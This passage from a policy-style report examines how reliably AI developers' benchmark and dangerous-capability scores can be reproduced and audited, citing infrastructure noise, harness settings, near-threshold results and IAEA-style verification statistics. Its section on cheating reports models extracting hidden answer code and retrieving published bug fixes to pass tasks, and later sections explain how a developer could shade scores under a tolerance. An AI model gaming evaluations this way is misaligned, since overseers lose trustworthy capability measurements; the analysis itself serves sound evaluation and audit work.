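They also rescored some of the finished programs from scratch, and the results changed by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from the agents' work rather than the scoring. An auditor could likewise rescore the developer's saved outputs before paying for a rerun. If the new score differs from the published one, the cause is in the scoring.

### Memory limits and crashes

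When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to memory. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommendation, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed short bursts above it.

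The company then ran the test at six resource levels with the same model, harness and tasks. From the strictest level to the unlimited one, the infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the model's score rose by 6 points.

With up to three times the recommended resources, fewer tasks crashed but the score stayed within the noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra resources made the test easier by letting the model use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On a second programming test, SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

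A 6-point effect is nearly as large as the gap in Case A, and two teams could produce it even if they used the same prompts. The effect may also favour the developer, which, as Anthropic points out, can reserve computers for its tests, while outside evaluators can't easily do so. Anthropic also suspects that scores vary with the time of day because traffic slows the model's responses, but it hasn't measured this.

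Anthropic suggests scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups match and are public. It also says the infrastructure effect comes on top of ordinary sampling error. An auditor who left the infrastructure effect out of the tolerance band would therefore flag some honest reports because the two teams had used different machines.

### Harnesses, prompts and attempts

Differences between harnesses can be much larger. ARC Prize's two test conditions, described earlier, differ mainly in what the model remembers. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best scores were 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second. Those two figures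 come from different settings for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model thinks before acting. The results for matching settings are:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
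| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Two teams could both use the Standard harness and still get scores 45 points apart because one chose maximum effort and the other chose low. With the Provider Adapter, the same choice hardly changes the score. So an auditor can't work out an allowance for each setting separately and add the allowances up.

OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem two months earlier, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly on the same benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long and discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

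OpenAI had a reason to look for this fault, because the low score made its model look bad. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, with a threshold of 80%. A developer could report GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, say truthfully that it came from a neutral, publicly documented harness, and investigate no further. An outside team using the same harness would get about the same score, even though the model would score well above the threshold in the other harness.

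Smaller choices, such as the wording of a prompt, can also change scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST tests models for the US government. When it evaluated the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it used a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, which only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score.

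The number of attempts can have a larger effect than that. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a configuration that solved 34.4% of its tasks in a single attempt, on average. Its score was 52.9% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and 15.5% when all five had to succeed. For a danger such as hacking, where an attacker can usually try again, 52.9% may be the most relevant score.

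### When the model cheats

Two teams can even disagree about a score when they have exactly the same records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

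| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests measure reliably |

The highest of the three figures is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's attempts were the same. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

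Evaluators usually count a cheating attempt as a failure, which is fair for ranking models on a leaderboard but isn't the cautious choice for safety. The attempt doesn't show whether the model could solve the task honestly, since it may never have seriously tried.

When a model can look up answers, closing the loophole and testing again gives a better estimate than counting every looked-up answer as a failure. Cursor, a company that sells AI programming tools, did this with SWE-bench Pro, where a model can sometimes find the published fix for a software bug in the project's history or online. Cursor found that the model Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. Counting all of those as failures would have cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. After Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model scored 73.0%, so it could solve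 many of the problems without the published fix. The restrictions may also have removed some legitimate help, in which case 73.0% is a little too low.

The same problem arises if an auditor closes the gap in Case A by disqualifying 14 of the outside party's successes. If the model could have solved most of those tasks without cheating, its score would be too low.

Cheating is also a problem for an auditor who takes the higher of two scores. In the flight-delay experiment, only 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, but they included the seven highest scores. At that rate, a team that makes ten runs has about a 28% chance of getting at least one rule-breaking run, which may well be its best. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided this problem by checking the code from every run. Excluding the rule-breaking runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences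 between the pairings' averages.

### Developers' scores against outside results

When an outside team repeats a simple question-and-answer test, it usually gets about the same score as the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared published scores for eight models, one per developer, with its own results on a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. The published score was higher for six of the eight models. Across all eight, published scores were an average of 0.7 points higher, which is well within chance. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate these scores systematically.

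The comparison was fairly lenient. Epoch's standard errors, between 2 and 3.2 points, appear to include variation from the choice of test questions, even though Epoch and the developers used the same questions. A developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points for this method to detect it.

Results have agreed less well on harder tests, where a model may use tools or think for a long time. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Both the model and the problem set may have changed in between, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI had also given a lower-bound score in line with Epoch's 10%, and that the public version used less computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough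 High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* records OpenAI's confirmation that the released model differed from the version tested earlier. That earlier version scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's puzzles within a cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, so compute alone can produce a gap of nearly 12 points.

The o3 case resembles Case C, with a high reported score and a low rerun. The large gap had several possible innocent explanations, and no published test distinguished among them, but people who suspected OpenAI of exaggeration could cite it. The gap was even larger for a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%. OpenAI had told o3-mini to use a Python tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's possible explanations: a better harness, more computing or a different selection of problems. Epoch added that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's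 methods.

The developer and the independent evaluator sometimes run different sets of tasks under the same test name. In a discussion of why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one programming benchmark for o3 and a related model because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it does on the missing 23.

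Government evaluators have mostly confirmed individual figures. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, mainly to check that it had set up the model correctly. This is a sensible way to catch a weak rerun, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the scores match can't then present the match as independent confirmation. CAISI also says that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and computing budget. An auditor using those scores would therefore expect them to be lower than the developer's.

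A developer can also give a misleading picture by choosing which correct scores to publish. CAISI (2026) tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and again reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond result. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set of tests, fixed in advance, it was about eight months behind. In a safety report, a developer would instead be tempted to choose tests on which the model looks weak. Rerunning the developer's tests wouldn't reveal this, because every score would be correct.

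### Scores that developers corrected themselves

Developers publish a long report called a *system card* with most major models, and sometimes revise it. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several corrected scores, all of them slightly lower than before:

| Test | First published | Corrected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 70.7% | 70.6% | Reporting error |
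| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | Three more cases of cheating found |
| BrowseComp (web research), one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Three more unintended solutions found |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Eleven more unintended solutions found |

In the last row, Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 problems, and the model still solved eight. For the single agent, Anthropic just marked the three solutions as wrong. The report therefore scores cheating differently in two versions of the same test, though the effect is tiny.

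Every correction is smaller than a quarter of a point, far below any tolerance discussed so far. None of them is a dangerous-capability score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, contained a more serious mistake. A figure originally showed scores on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and Anthropic replaced them with scores on the semi-private puzzles on the day it published the card. It also corrected its account of the training data, because the model had trained on a mixture that included puzzles from the public test set. By the definition used here, the original figure was misreporting, but the error was clerical.

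### Results close to a limit

Claude Opus 4.5 also shows what a near-threshold result looks like in practice. The card includes several results within a few percent of a limit that Anthropic had set in advance:

| Test | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 21 of 45 (46.7%) | Above 50% | Just below |
| AI research tasks, second suite | 0.604 | 0.6 | Just above |
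| Virology trial, score relative to the control group | 1.97 times | Above 2 times | Just below |

On the programming test, the standard error is about 7.4 points if the model made one attempt at each problem. The result is only 3.3 points below the limit, and a model with a true score of exactly 50% would solve 21 or fewer problems about 38% of the time. The 95% guard band described earlier would have required the model to solve no more than 16.

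Anthropic defines the limit as an average over ten trials. If 21 is such an average, the standard error is smaller. Using Miller's illustration again, it would be about 4.7 percentage points for hard problems in general and about 1.9 for these 45 problems alone. Even with the smaller of these errors, the score is only about 1.7 standard errors below the limit. Solving two more problems wouldn't have changed the protections Claude Opus 4.5 was released under, though. The test measures an early checkpoint, by which Anthropic aimed to have a set of protections called ASL-3 in place or nearly so, and Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 anyway.

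In the virology trial, experts with doctorates wrote laboratory instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who could use Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the average of the control group, which had only the internet and so scored about 0.339. If the control group had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have reached 2. The verdict therefore depended on a difference of about 0.005 in the scores of people who weren't using the model. An outside team that repeated the trial with new participants would be very unlikely to match the control group's average that closely.

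The model was further from reaching the trial's second limit. Anthropic would also have treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the assisted group as an important signal, but the group averaged 5.8. Anthropic called both limits highly conservative, since even one critical failure would probably make the instructions unusable.

The score of 0.604 on the research suite exceeded the limit of 0.6, but this led only to closer scrutiny. Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as a level below which it could confidently rule out the dangerous capability, so a higher score left the question open. The limit works like the bottom of a guard band, and if a second team had measured 0.596, it would probably have changed only the amount of discussion.

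Tests of behaviour can also have small margins. xAI's Grok 4.1 had a dishonesty rate of 0.49, against the company's limit of 0.50. Even with 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, more than the 1-point margin. But this rate measures a *propensity* (what a model tends to do) rather than a capability, so the argument that a score is only a lower bound doesn't apply. If an outside team finds a prompt that makes the model lie more, it has measured the model in a different situation, and the lower rate may still be right for ordinary use.

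Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever version scored highest. This is cautious, but an outside team testing the released version will tend to get a lower score, as in Case C, even if both sides tested and reported correctly.

### Decisions that no longer depend on one score

Many of these tests are now too easy to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded most of the limits in Anthropic's first suite of AI research tasks, and Anthropic said the suite was no longer useful for ruling out dangerous abilities. The relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed it, based partly on a survey of 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest users of its programming tool. None thought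 the model had crossed it.

Even a survey's result can depend on which average is used. Anthropic had specified that it would rule out the capability if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below three times normal output. The median was twice normal output (a 100% improvement), but the mean was 3.2 times (220%), so the second condition would not have been met if it had used the mean. The median is less sensitive to a few high estimates.

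Anthropic said that its decision on Claude Opus 4.6 rested primarily on the survey and on qualitative impressions. It had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard required above the threshold, so that compliance wouldn't depend on difficult judgements near the threshold. This is close to treating the model as having crossed the threshold when the measurement can't settle whether it has.

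METR reached its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar way. It had no usable time horizon, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it judged that the model didn't meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

An outsider can't rerun these judgements the way it can rerun a test. A second survey would need people who know the developer's work and use the model every day, and most of them work for the developer. The numerical tolerance still applies to the tests that feed into the decision, but the decision now depends less on those tests, so reproducing their scores confirms less of it.

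### How much of this could be concealment

The experiments above convincingly separate the effects of chance from those of set-up for several programming tests. They give an auditor no strong reason to suspect dishonesty in Case A, because a memory limit or a missing prompt could account for most of the 7-point gap.

Experiments like these can't identify concealment, though. If OpenAI had known about the two settings and left them off to keep a dangerous score low, its experiment would have given the same 13.3% and 38.3%.

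The lack of documented cases of under-reporting is also less reassuring than it sounds. Finding one requires a developer's dangerous-capability score and an outside result on the same test, and few such pairs exist. For example, CAISI measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability on two benchmarks, but Z.ai had published no cyber scores to compare with the results.

Outside evaluators may also need permission to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of the report's conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked risk conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

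To prove deliberate under-reporting, an investigator would need evidence such as an unpublished internal run with a higher score, or a message showing that someone chose the weaker set-up because it would produce a lower score.

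## What a developer can do with a known tolerance

A developer that knows the tolerance can *shade* its report, meaning it reports a somewhat lower score than its best testing supports. It can change the number or, at less risk, test with a weaker set-up. No published case shows a developer deliberately understating a dangerous capability, but a tolerance that can delay a release has to work even if the developer has studied it.

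The rules leave different amounts of room for this. Suppose the threshold is 50%, each test has 200 tasks, and the outside team happens to measure the model's true score exactly. The lowest reports that would pass are roughly these:

| Rule | True score 40% | True score 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided statistical tolerance | 31% | 38% |
| One-sided flagging test | 32% | 40% |
| Clearing test, 10-point margin | 38% | 46% |
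| Sliding tolerance, k = 0.5 | 30% | 46% |
| Sliding tolerance measured from the rerun, k = 0.5 | 35% | 47% |

Shading helps the developer whose model scores 48% most. The acceptance limit for 200 tasks is 44.2%, so the model fails if the developer reports its score honestly. It passes if the developer reports 43%, and the 5-point gap between that report and a rerun at 48% is within the statistical tolerance and is not flagged. If the regulator applies the limit to the higher valid score, the model fails on the rerun's 48%, so the developer gains from shading only if nobody reruns the test.

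### How a low report widens the sliding tolerance

The sliding tolerance is strict at 48% but the loosest of the five rules at 40%. It is a fixed share, k, of the distance between the reported score and the threshold, so it grows as the reported score falls. With k = 0.5, a developer that honestly reports 40% gets a tolerance of 5 points. If it reports 30% instead, the tolerance is half of the 20-point distance to the threshold, or 10 points. A rerun that scores 40% then differs from the reported score by exactly 10 points, so the report passes.

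In general, the largest understatement that passes is k/(1 − k) times the distance from the model's true score to the threshold. At k = 0.5, the understatement can equal that distance. At k = 0.75, it can be three times the distance, so with a threshold of 50%, the developer could report 10% for a model that scores 40%.

The repair is to measure the distance from the rerun score:

$$\text{tolerance} = k\,(T-X)$$

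A rerun of 40% now gives a tolerance of 5 points whatever the developer reported, so the auditor flags any report below 35%. Cases A and B get tolerances of 0.5 and 12.5 points, and their verdicts stay the same. The repaired rule is equivalent to the old one with a smaller multiplier, since applying k = 0.5 to the rerun's distance from the threshold gives the same verdicts as applying k = 1/3 to the report's distance. A regulator could keep the old formula and lower k, but the developer would still have more room than the stated k suggests.

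Chance is a bigger problem for the repaired rule than for the old formula, because a rerun that comes out high by luck both widens the gap and narrows the tolerance. With 200 fresh tasks per run and a true score of 40%, the repaired rule would flag about 21% of honest reports, against 10% under the old formula with the same k. Reducing the 21% to 5% would take about 840 tasks per run. The auditor could instead add an allowance for chance to the tolerance, but with 200 tasks per run, a report of 25% for this model would then pass about half the time.

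### Many small understatements

A developer can also stay inside the tolerance on every test. Suppose it files nine independent tests and shades each by 0.8 standard errors of the gap, which on the invented test is about 4 points, or 8 tasks. About 21% of honest reruns show a gap at least that large, so no single test justifies an inquiry. To judge the tests together, the auditor divides each gap by its standard error, adds the results and divides by the square root of the number of tests, m:

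$$z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{X_i-R_i}{SE_i}$$

The nine gaps add up to 7.2, and dividing by 3 gives 2.4. Chance alone would produce a combined value that high only about 0.8% of the time.

The gaps would scatter around 0.8, so the auditor wouldn't always see 2.4. With a 5% error rate, the combined test detects this developer's understatement about 78% of the time, compared with about 20% for a single test. Nine separate tests detect it about 31% of the time if each uses a stricter limit to keep the overall error rate at 5%. But the combined test is poor at detecting one large understatement among eight honest reports. If the developer understates one score by 3 standard errors, the separate tests detect it about 68% of the time and the combined test only 26%. An auditor therefore needs both methods and has to divide the error rate between them.

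The calculation assumes that the nine gaps are independent, which is doubtful when all nine tests measure one model, often with one harness. If the outside team has a better harness, or a slightly later version of the model, all nine rerun scores rise together, and the auditor has measured the same difference nine times. With a correlation of 0.2 between the gaps, the combined value falls from 2.4 to about 1.5, which chance alone would exceed 7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 1.1. Adding tests hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.2 even an unlimited number would raise the combined value only to 1.8.

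A high combined value also doesn't show intent, only that the developer's scores are lower across the board.

### How nuclear inspectors compare declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to deal with shaded reports for decades. It checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power plants and fuel factories to weapons. *Accountancy Verification* (1996), a chapter by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, describes the procedure. The plant's operator reports how much material it has, and inspectors check the report with their own measurements, usually on a random sample.

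An operator that has removed plutonium will declare more than is there, whereas the concern in AI is that a developer with a dangerous model will report less capability than the model has.

Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, set out the two tests that the agency can apply. One compares each container's declared amount with the inspectors' measurement, and raises an alarm if the declared amount is higher by more than about three standard deviations of the measurement error. The other test adds up the differences. If the plant has N containers and inspectors remeasure n of them, the statistic is

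$$D=\frac{N}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(O_j-I_j)$$

where O is the operator's figure and I the inspectors'. D estimates how much material is missing from the whole plant. If inspectors find an average of 40 grams less than declared in a sample from 200 containers, D is 8 kilograms.

Eight kilograms of plutonium is one *significant quantity*, roughly what a country would need for one bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that in 1977 an advisory group proposed numbers for the agency's detection goals, which covered the significant quantity, the time allowed for detecting its loss, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm. The group called its numbers provisional guidelines.

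Burr and colleagues show how such goals determine the size of an inspection. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, requires the standard deviation of D to be at most 8 divided by 3.3, or about 2.4 kilograms. The alarm then sounds at 4 kilograms, halfway between no loss and the 8 kilograms needed for a bomb. In their simulated plant, with 200 items of about 1 kilogram each, inspectors have to remeasure 22 items to meet these goals. An alarm set at three standard deviations would almost never sound falsely, but it would catch the same loss only about 62% of the time.

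Inspectors at the same plant might want both tests. Suppose the operator hides the loss of 8 kilograms by overstating every item by 40 grams. Each overstatement is 4% of the item, which is about 0.8 standard deviations of the measurement error and far below the item-by-item limit of 15%. The summed test detects the loss 95% of the time. If the operator instead empties eight containers, any one of them would fail the item-by-item test, but a random sample of 22 would miss all eight about 39% of the time.

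Theory and recent work partly support this division of labour. In *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991) show that the summed test is best when the total falsification is small. They also found strong numerical evidence, in a case where the inspector checks two figures out of three, that it is no longer best when the falsification is large. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) report that the agency's sampling plans still assume item-by-item tests, and examine whether adding the summed test could let inspectors measure fewer items.

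More measurements don't remove an error that all of them share. If random errors have variance $\sigma_R^2$ and shared errors have variance $\sigma_S^2$, then in the simpler version of the model that Burr and colleagues use

$$\sigma_D^2=N^2\left(\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}+\sigma_S^2\right)$$

Only the random part shrinks as n grows. In the example, the shared error is about 0.5% and contributes about 1 kilogram to the uncertainty. If it were 2%, it would contribute 4 kilograms, and inspectors couldn't meet the goal even by measuring everything. A difference between two AI teams' harnesses has the same effect on the combined test.

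The agency estimates both kinds of error from differences found in earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues conclude that two inspections with two measurements each are too few for this, and that three to five inspections with ten measurements each are usually feasible. An AI auditor would need dozens of paired scores before it could base a tolerance on experience. It would also have to watch for developers whose tolerance was wider because their past reports were erratic.

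An AI regulator could follow the same order of steps, first deciding what size of understatement matters and then making the rerun large enough to detect it. If 6 points matter, a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm require about 1,500 fresh tasks in each run. But the regulator couldn't add up the differences from separate tests. Kilograms from different containers can add up to a bomb, while 4 points on a hacking test and 4 on a biology test don't add up to any particular danger. The combined z is evidence about the quality of the reports.

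### Passing two checks separately

*Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes a two-step inspection. Inspectors first compare the operator's figures with their own. If they find no significant difference, they use the operator's figures to calculate whether any material is missing. A dishonest operator can therefore hide part of a loss in the uncertainty of the first step and the rest in the uncertainty of the second.

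The developer that reports 43% for a model scoring 48% does much the same, because its report passes the tolerance and then the acceptance limit.

Avenhaus and Leitner (1983), in *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data*, cite earlier work showing that, under certain assumptions, the best procedure for a single accounting period is to correct the operator's balance by the difference D before testing it. For a single AI test, correcting the reported score by the gap just gives the rerun score. The correction is more useful when outsiders rerun only part of a set. If they rerun three of nine tests and score 4 points higher on average, the regulator could add 4 points to each of the other six scores. A reported 42% would become 46% and fail. But with only three reruns, the standard error of that correction is nearly 3 points, and the gap may not carry over to the other tests, since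 a developer who tested hacking badly may have tested biology well.

Avenhaus and Canty ask whether inspectors should use the operator's figures at all, given that the system exists because the operator might falsify them. A regulator can partly address this concern by using the higher valid score, because it then relies on the developer's figure only when that figure is above the rerun's.

### When honesty is the better choice

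Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter a developer. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study an inspector who announces a test procedure before the other side decides whether to cheat. Let G be the developer's gain from cheating undetected, L its loss if caught, F the cost of a false flag to an honest developer and a the false alarm rate. In their simplest model, honesty is at least as good as cheating when

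$$P(\text{caught}) \ge \frac{G+aF}{G+L}$$

Suppose a developer loses four times the gain from cheating if it is caught and half that gain if it is falsely flagged, and the false alarm rate is 5%. Deterring it then requires at least a 20.5% chance of catching it. A flagging test with 200 tasks catches a 7-point understatement about 40% of the time, which is enough. It catches a 4-point understatement about 20% of the time, which is just short, but the combined test on nine such reports is more than enough. If the developer lost only as much from being caught as it gained from cheating, the required chance would be 51%.

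False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honest developers suffer too. Suppose a false flag does as much damage as a true one, perhaps because the press reports both the same way. At the earlier 4 to 1 ratio, the chance of detection needed for deterrence is 24% if the false alarm rate is 5% and 44% if it is 30%. *Inspector Leadership*, another chapter by Avenhaus and Canty, points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that in practice the inspected party complies in the vast majority of cases.

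The simple model assumes that a developer gains the same amount from cheating however much it falsifies its score. But understating a score by 2 points gains a developer very little unless it moves the score below the threshold, so deterrence matters most for understatements large enough to change a decision. The gain from those could be very large, and the penalty has to grow with it.

Avenhaus and Okada also consider inspections repeated over time, where the useful measure is how long the inspector takes to raise an alarm. With a separate flagging test on each release, an honest developer would go 20 releases on average before a false flag. A developer that shades its score by 4 points each time would be flagged after about five. Pooling results across releases would catch the shading sooner, but any delay is too long if the first of those models is the dangerous one.

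### Publishing the tolerance

Keeping the tolerance secret makes it harder for a developer to misstate its score by as much as the limit allows, but it helps less than it seems to. Anyone who knows the number of tasks can guess a statistical tolerance fairly well, and a company that files reports every few months can learn the rest from which ones the auditor questions. Chance already gives some of the protection that secrecy would add, because the developer doesn't know what the rerun will score, and the auditor can still flag a report that was misstated by less than the limit.

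An auditor who keeps the procedure secret also loses the advantage of announcing it first. In the model, the inspector's announcement leads the other side to comply, and Avenhaus and Okada say that various international safeguards systems work this way. But the announcement has to be credible, and an auditor who is free to cancel reruns will be tempted to do so once developers are reporting honestly, because the reruns then look like a waste of money.

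A published tolerance can still become an allowance that every developer uses. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests whose inputs the tested party can falsify at a cost. In the paper's model, the best test for the approver sets a stricter standard than the real one and relies on some parties that meet the real standard to falsify their inputs in order to pass. For AI, a regulator that expects developers to shade their scores down by 4 points might lower its limit from 44% to 40%. A developer with a true score of 43% would then have to shade its score to pass, and it would be odd for a safety rule to reward that. The best test in the model also approves some non-compliant cases, to reduce their incentive to falsify. That may suit a car emissions test, but few regulators would knowingly give a dangerous model a chance of release.

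Auditors can look for signs that developers are aiming at a limit. *Variation Sampling*, a text on quality control, notes that many parts "hugging" a specification may mean that somebody has sorted them. Several reported scores between 42% and 44%, just below an acceptance limit of 44.2%, would deserve similar scrutiny. As in manufacturing, the explanation may be innocent. For example, a company may stop training a model when its score gets close to the limit.

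On this evidence, it is better to publish the formula, the error rates and the consequences, but keep the rerun's tasks and which tests will be rerun secret until the developer has filed its scores. Honest developers can then plan how large their tests should be, while a dishonest one doesn't know which of its scores an outsider will check.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

Auditors with a small budget will want to rerun the tests with scores closest to the threshold. If they rely on reported scores to choose those tests, they repeat the fault in the sliding tolerance, because a developer whose model scores 48% can avoid the rerun by reporting 30%.

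Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, arrive at almost the opposite policy. Their example is a home exam in which students report their own marks and the teacher can check a few of them by making them resit. The chance of a check rises with the mark claimed. Suppose every student gets at least 0.6 without a check, and a student caught lying gets zero. The teacher checks a claim of 0.8 with probability 25% and a claim of 1.0 with probability 40%. A liar would average 0.6 in either case, which any student can get honestly, so lying brings no gain. If marks were distributed like scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, the teacher could keep the average error in marks below 5% by checking 20% of students.

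For dangerous capabilities, a low score is the favourable claim, so by this logic low scores should face the most checks. It would be sensible to give more checks to scores that are low compared with what the model's public benchmark results suggest, because simply checking the lowest scores would waste reruns on small models already known to be weak.

The exam result assumes that a resit reveals the student's true mark. Meir and colleagues find the problem much harder when resits are noisy, as reruns are. Their rules for that case require negative marks and are fair to honest students only on average.

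Predictable selection can also draw effort away from work that is unlikely to be checked. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment with 182 experienced auditors. They planned more hours for accounts they expected regulators to inspect, even when the risk of error there was unchanged, and took hours away from other accounts. An AI developer that expects outsiders to rerun only its biology tests may likewise elicit capabilities carefully in those tests and rush the hacking tests.

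Purely random selection avoids both problems but often misses shaded scores. If a developer shades three tests out of 20 and the auditor reruns five at random, there is a 40% chance that the auditor picks none of the three. If each rerun of a shaded test detects the shading four times in five, the developer goes undetected about half the time.

A mixed rule seems best. Every test would have some minimum chance of a rerun, and the chance would be higher for reports that are near the threshold or look too low. The auditor would draw the tests to rerun after the developer had filed everything. If the minimum were one in three and a rerun had the same four-in-five chance of detection, a developer who understated the score on any single test would face a 27% chance of being caught, more than the 20.5% needed in the earlier example.

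None of this works if the developer can influence the rerun. In the exam, a student gains nothing by doing badly at the resit, because a lower result never raises the mark, but a developer wants the rerun score to be low. Under the repaired sliding rule, each point the developer takes off the rerun narrows the gap between a low report and the rerun by a point and widens the tolerance by half a point. If a model truly scores 40% but the developer gives the outside team a restricted version that scores 34%, the lowest score it can report and still pass drops from 35% to 26%.

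## Who should set the margin

Every rule discussed so far requires somebody to choose at least one number. In Case A, the combined score of 45.5% passes with a guard band of 1.645 times the standard uncertainty and fails with a guard band of twice that uncertainty, so whoever picks the multiplier decides whether the company may release the model.

### Measurement and judgement

Disagreements about the standard uncertainty, unlike those about the multiplier, can be settled with more data. If the tasks in Case A turn out to be related, and the standard uncertainty of the combined score is 4.7 points instead of 2.5, the acceptance limit drops from 45.9% to 42.3%. Statisticians can determine whether the tasks are related without discussing how dangerous the model is.

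The multiplier sets the accepted risk of false clearance, which is 5% at 1.645 and 2.3% at 2. More data can't show which of these is right. The lower risk gives more protection to people the model might harm, but it places a burden on the developer and its customers. Somebody has to judge how the two harms compare before the cost-ratio formula can convert that judgment into a multiplier.

Setting a discrepancy tolerance also involves both a statistical calculation and a value judgment. A statistician can calculate how often two honestly conducted runs differ by 7 points. Deciding how many honest developers to put through an inquiry, and how large an understatement is worth finding, requires a judgment about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

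### Developers

A developer knows more than anyone else about how it tested its model, including which prompts its engineers tried, whether scores were still rising when testing stopped, and how its earlier estimates compared with later results. It can also adjust the margin for each new model, while a margin set by an outsider might be out of date by the next release.

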